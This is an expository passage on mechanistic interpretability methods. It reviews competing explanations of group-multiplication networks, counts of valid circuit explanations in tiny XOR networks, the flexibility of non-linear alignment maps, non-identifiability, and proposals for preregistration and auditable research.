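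Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. They say the network sorts shuffles into cosets, which are sets such as "all shuffles that send the card in place 1 to place 5". The shuffle xy is in this set if y sends the card in place 1 to some middle place, and x sends the card in that same middle place to place 5. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

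| Middle place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from y, which sends the card in place 1 there | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number from x, which sends the card there to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The numbers cancel if the middle places match. But if y sends the card to place 2 and x takes the card from place 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron is active and counts against every answer that sends the card in place 1 to place 5. The neuron outputs 0 when the sum is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to cover those cases. Neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final place are enough to single out the right answer.

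Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset, which the matrix account doesn't predict. When they removed the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. When they reversed the sign of the numbers from one shuffle, accuracy fell to 0%, but it stayed at 100% when they reversed the signs for both shuffles. Making negative sums positive instead of setting them to 0 reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

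Most of the earlier evidence also fits this account. An answer loses points for each card it sends to the wrong place, and the trace also measures how many cards the answer gets right. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is the single number 1 or −1.

### One structure behind both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the two groups had described the same neurons. The 4×4 matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space just as the shuffles rearrange the cards. Each neuron combines one of these vectors, b, with a fixed direction, a. The number it gets from y is a · ρ(y)b, up to sign and scale.

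This number can take only five values, because ρ(y)b is always one of the five vectors. It is therefore constant on each coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(y), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties must have this form.

The new account also explains why the neuron's five numbers add up to zero in the trained networks, as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 do. The five vectors add up to zero, so the numbers must too. The coset account would work equally well with a constant added to each number, as in 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3, as long as the numbers from x were the negatives of these.

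The interventions did not settle the matter, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the coset account cannot hold and got results in the same direction. Two of the results also follow from Wu and colleagues' own account. Reversing both signs replaces a with −a, which gives another working circuit, and making negative sums positive adds the two circuits together. Stander and colleagues count the lower loss as evidence against matrix multiplication, but Chughtai and colleagues had left open how the neurons multiply, so no prediction about the loss follows from their account.

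A harder test was to turn each explanation into a guarantee. Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network faster than by trying all 14,400 pairs:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair, find how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Find how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
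4. Count the pairs where the lead is larger than the difference.

If the right answer leads by 8 and the differences can't reduce that lead by more than 5, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by as much as 12, the program can't count that pair. A false explanation therefore lowers the guarantee and can never raise it.

In 100 networks, the coset explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 0%. The new explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average, with close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. Checking it took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee deviated from the explanation, for instance because *a* differed between neurons.

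A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, since Wu and colleagues may have made overly cautious assumptions when they turned it into a program. They report no separate figure for the matrix account, which doesn't describe the neurons in enough detail to build an idealised network. So no test showed that one of the original accounts was right and the other wrong. Both groups had found real properties of single neurons, but neither had fully described how the neurons work together.

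### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In that case a third account could include the other two, but this may not always be possible. To find out how many explanations pass the field's usual tests, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

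They first tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. A neuron can have several readings. For example, one that adds inputs A and B can output 0, 1 or 2. If values of 1 or more count as "true", it computes A OR B, and if only 2 counts as "true", it computes A AND B.

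They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that implement it. They tested whether changing a variable in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms they had listed for XOR.

| What they counted in one XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
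| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of readings per circuit | 535.8 |
| Circuits with a reading, in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches with either of two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect matches. In other networks trained on single logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match.

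The counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network could contain two copies of it. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that hardly matters. Disagreement about which algorithm the network uses is more serious, because the proposed algorithms have different intermediate steps.

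It is unclear how many explanations to expect in large language models. Networks with more neurons had more explanations, but training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models have far more neurons and also learn far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Combining any one of these with all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 too.

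### Maps that are too flexible

Matching an algorithm to a network requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns linear maps of this kind, but the definition of a match doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

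A small example shows how this is possible. One way to compute XOR is

V = A AND B, W = A OR B, output = W AND NOT V

In any network that computes XOR and has a layer with a different activation for each of the four inputs, a flexible map can act as a lookup table that labels each activation with the V and W of its input. The network's output must also match the algorithm's after an intervention. Replacing the value of V for the input (0, 0) with its value for (1, 1) gives V = 1 and W = 0, a combination that no input produces. The algorithm outputs 0 for this combination, so the map can assign it to any unused activation from which the network also outputs 0.

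The algorithm now passes every test, although whoever built the map supplied the labels. The same procedure works for other ways of computing XOR, and needs only activations that differ between inputs and enough spare activations that lead to each output. Random layers usually meet the first condition too, so it doesn't require training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the same work and says that these methods can produce explanations for random networks in general.

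A linear map has much less freedom because it must read each variable from a fixed direction or set of directions. A good match with a linear map is therefore more informative, as long as the network stores its variables that way. If it doesn't, the search may miss the algorithm the network uses. Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma, because without the linear restriction there is no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy.

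The controls for probes and DAS also help here, such as fitting the same kind of map to a randomised network or to an algorithm the network is known not to use. Testing on new inputs exposes a lookup table, but not necessarily a larger map that works out A and B from the activation and then computes V itself, since that map could also succeed on new inputs.

### Why the evidence may not decide

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations determine it uniquely. An explanation is **non-identifiable** if several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of this problem:

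- **Underspecification:** the data are too limited to separate the candidates. This mainly affects probes, SAEs and other methods that only observe the network.
- **Overdetermination:** the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. This mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery.

Consider two networks that each copy their input x along two pathways, so that a = x and b = x. The first network outputs a and ignores b. The second outputs whichever is larger. For x = 1, the outputs are:

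| | First network: output = a | Second network: output = max(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1 | 1 |
| a removed | 0 | 1 |
| b removed | 1 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

Observation alone can't distinguish the two networks, because a, b and the output are always equal in both. This is underspecification, and removing a resolves it. The second network is overdetermined. A researcher who keeps only a will find a perfect circuit, and so will one who keeps only b, because the network has both. Removing each pathway alone and then both together shows that either pathway is enough.

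*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reducing underspecification by restricting which explanations are allowed, and dealing with overdetermination by asking richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions. A restriction has to be justified, though. Choosing the smallest circuit would not help here, because a and b are equally small.

When researchers can't narrow the candidate explanations to one, they can still report which ones remain. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot separate. Their example is two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the evidence may support a claim about the pair but not about either one alone.

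### Whether one explanation is enough

A realist would say that the network runs one particular algorithm and that researchers should keep looking until they find it. The history of the group networks gives this view some support, since two apparently conflicting accounts turned out to be parts of a better one. The counts from tiny networks don't refute it, because they show that the usual tests are too weak to pick out a single explanation, and stronger tests might do better. But there may be a limit to what any test can distinguish. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions.

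Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

Simplicity also depends on what researchers count. Chughtai and colleagues expected their networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, but the networks learned one representation with 4×4 matrices much more often than another with matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues counted neurons instead. A complete circuit needs at least 5² = 25 neurons for the common representation and 10² = 100 for the rarer one. Ranking all the representations in a similar way matched the order of how often the networks learned them. This is a success for their account, although they knew the frequencies before they explained them.

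Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view, and the developers of DAS defended their method partly on these grounds. This is reasonable for many purposes. An engineer who wants a toxicity filter may not care which of two equivalent circuits it reads.

Relying on an explanation is riskier in situations that nobody has tested, because two explanations can agree on every available prompt and differ on the next one. In the example with two pathways, someone who believed that the second network used only a would wrongly expect removing a to switch off the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues accept usefulness as a goal but want researchers to state the conditions under which a method that works now should keep working.

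### Predictions that could fail

Psychologists had a related problem with explaining results after the fact, and they responded in part with preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data. An interpretability team could do the same with little extra work. For the negation feature, the team would specify the test sentences, the size of the expected drop and the result that would make them stop calling it a negation feature. The plan should also require that, if nothing changes and the team suspects a backup component, they predict which component it is and what will happen when both are removed.

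A prediction is most useful when a rival explanation contradicts it. In the group networks, the coset explanation and the later account both predict an improvement from making negative sums positive, so that test couldn't distinguish them. A better test is whether a neuron's five numbers add up to zero, because only the later account requires that. Before choosing an experiment, researchers can write down what each explanation predicts, and skip experiments for which all the predictions are the same.

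New inputs help for the same reason, but only when the explanations predict different results for them. The group networks had no new inputs left to try, since researchers could test all 14,400 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues tried new groups instead and found that their account fitted every time. This showed that the pattern was general, but another account could also explain the regularities they measured.

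*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a shared platform that would make such disputes easier to follow. Researchers could post replications, failed replications and criticism of a paper at any time after publication, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, which experts would verify. These guidelines would set minimum requirements, and Lan and colleagues warn against treating them as a checklist that certifies a study as correct.

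Their opening example is the group dispute, which they attribute to inconsistent methods. But Stander and colleagues had used the same set-up as Chughtai and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues trace the disagreement to structure that both earlier studies had missed. The proposed guidelines might not have prevented this, since one of them is to run interventions such as ablations, and both studies had done so.

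Tracking what each claim depends on looks more promising. The claim that the network multiplies matrices depended on a step inside the neurons that Chughtai and colleagues had not fully worked out. An auditor who listed the evidence for each step would have found that gap without a rival theory. The proposal is still untested and would need reviewers, so Lan and colleagues call for a community effort to encourage participation.
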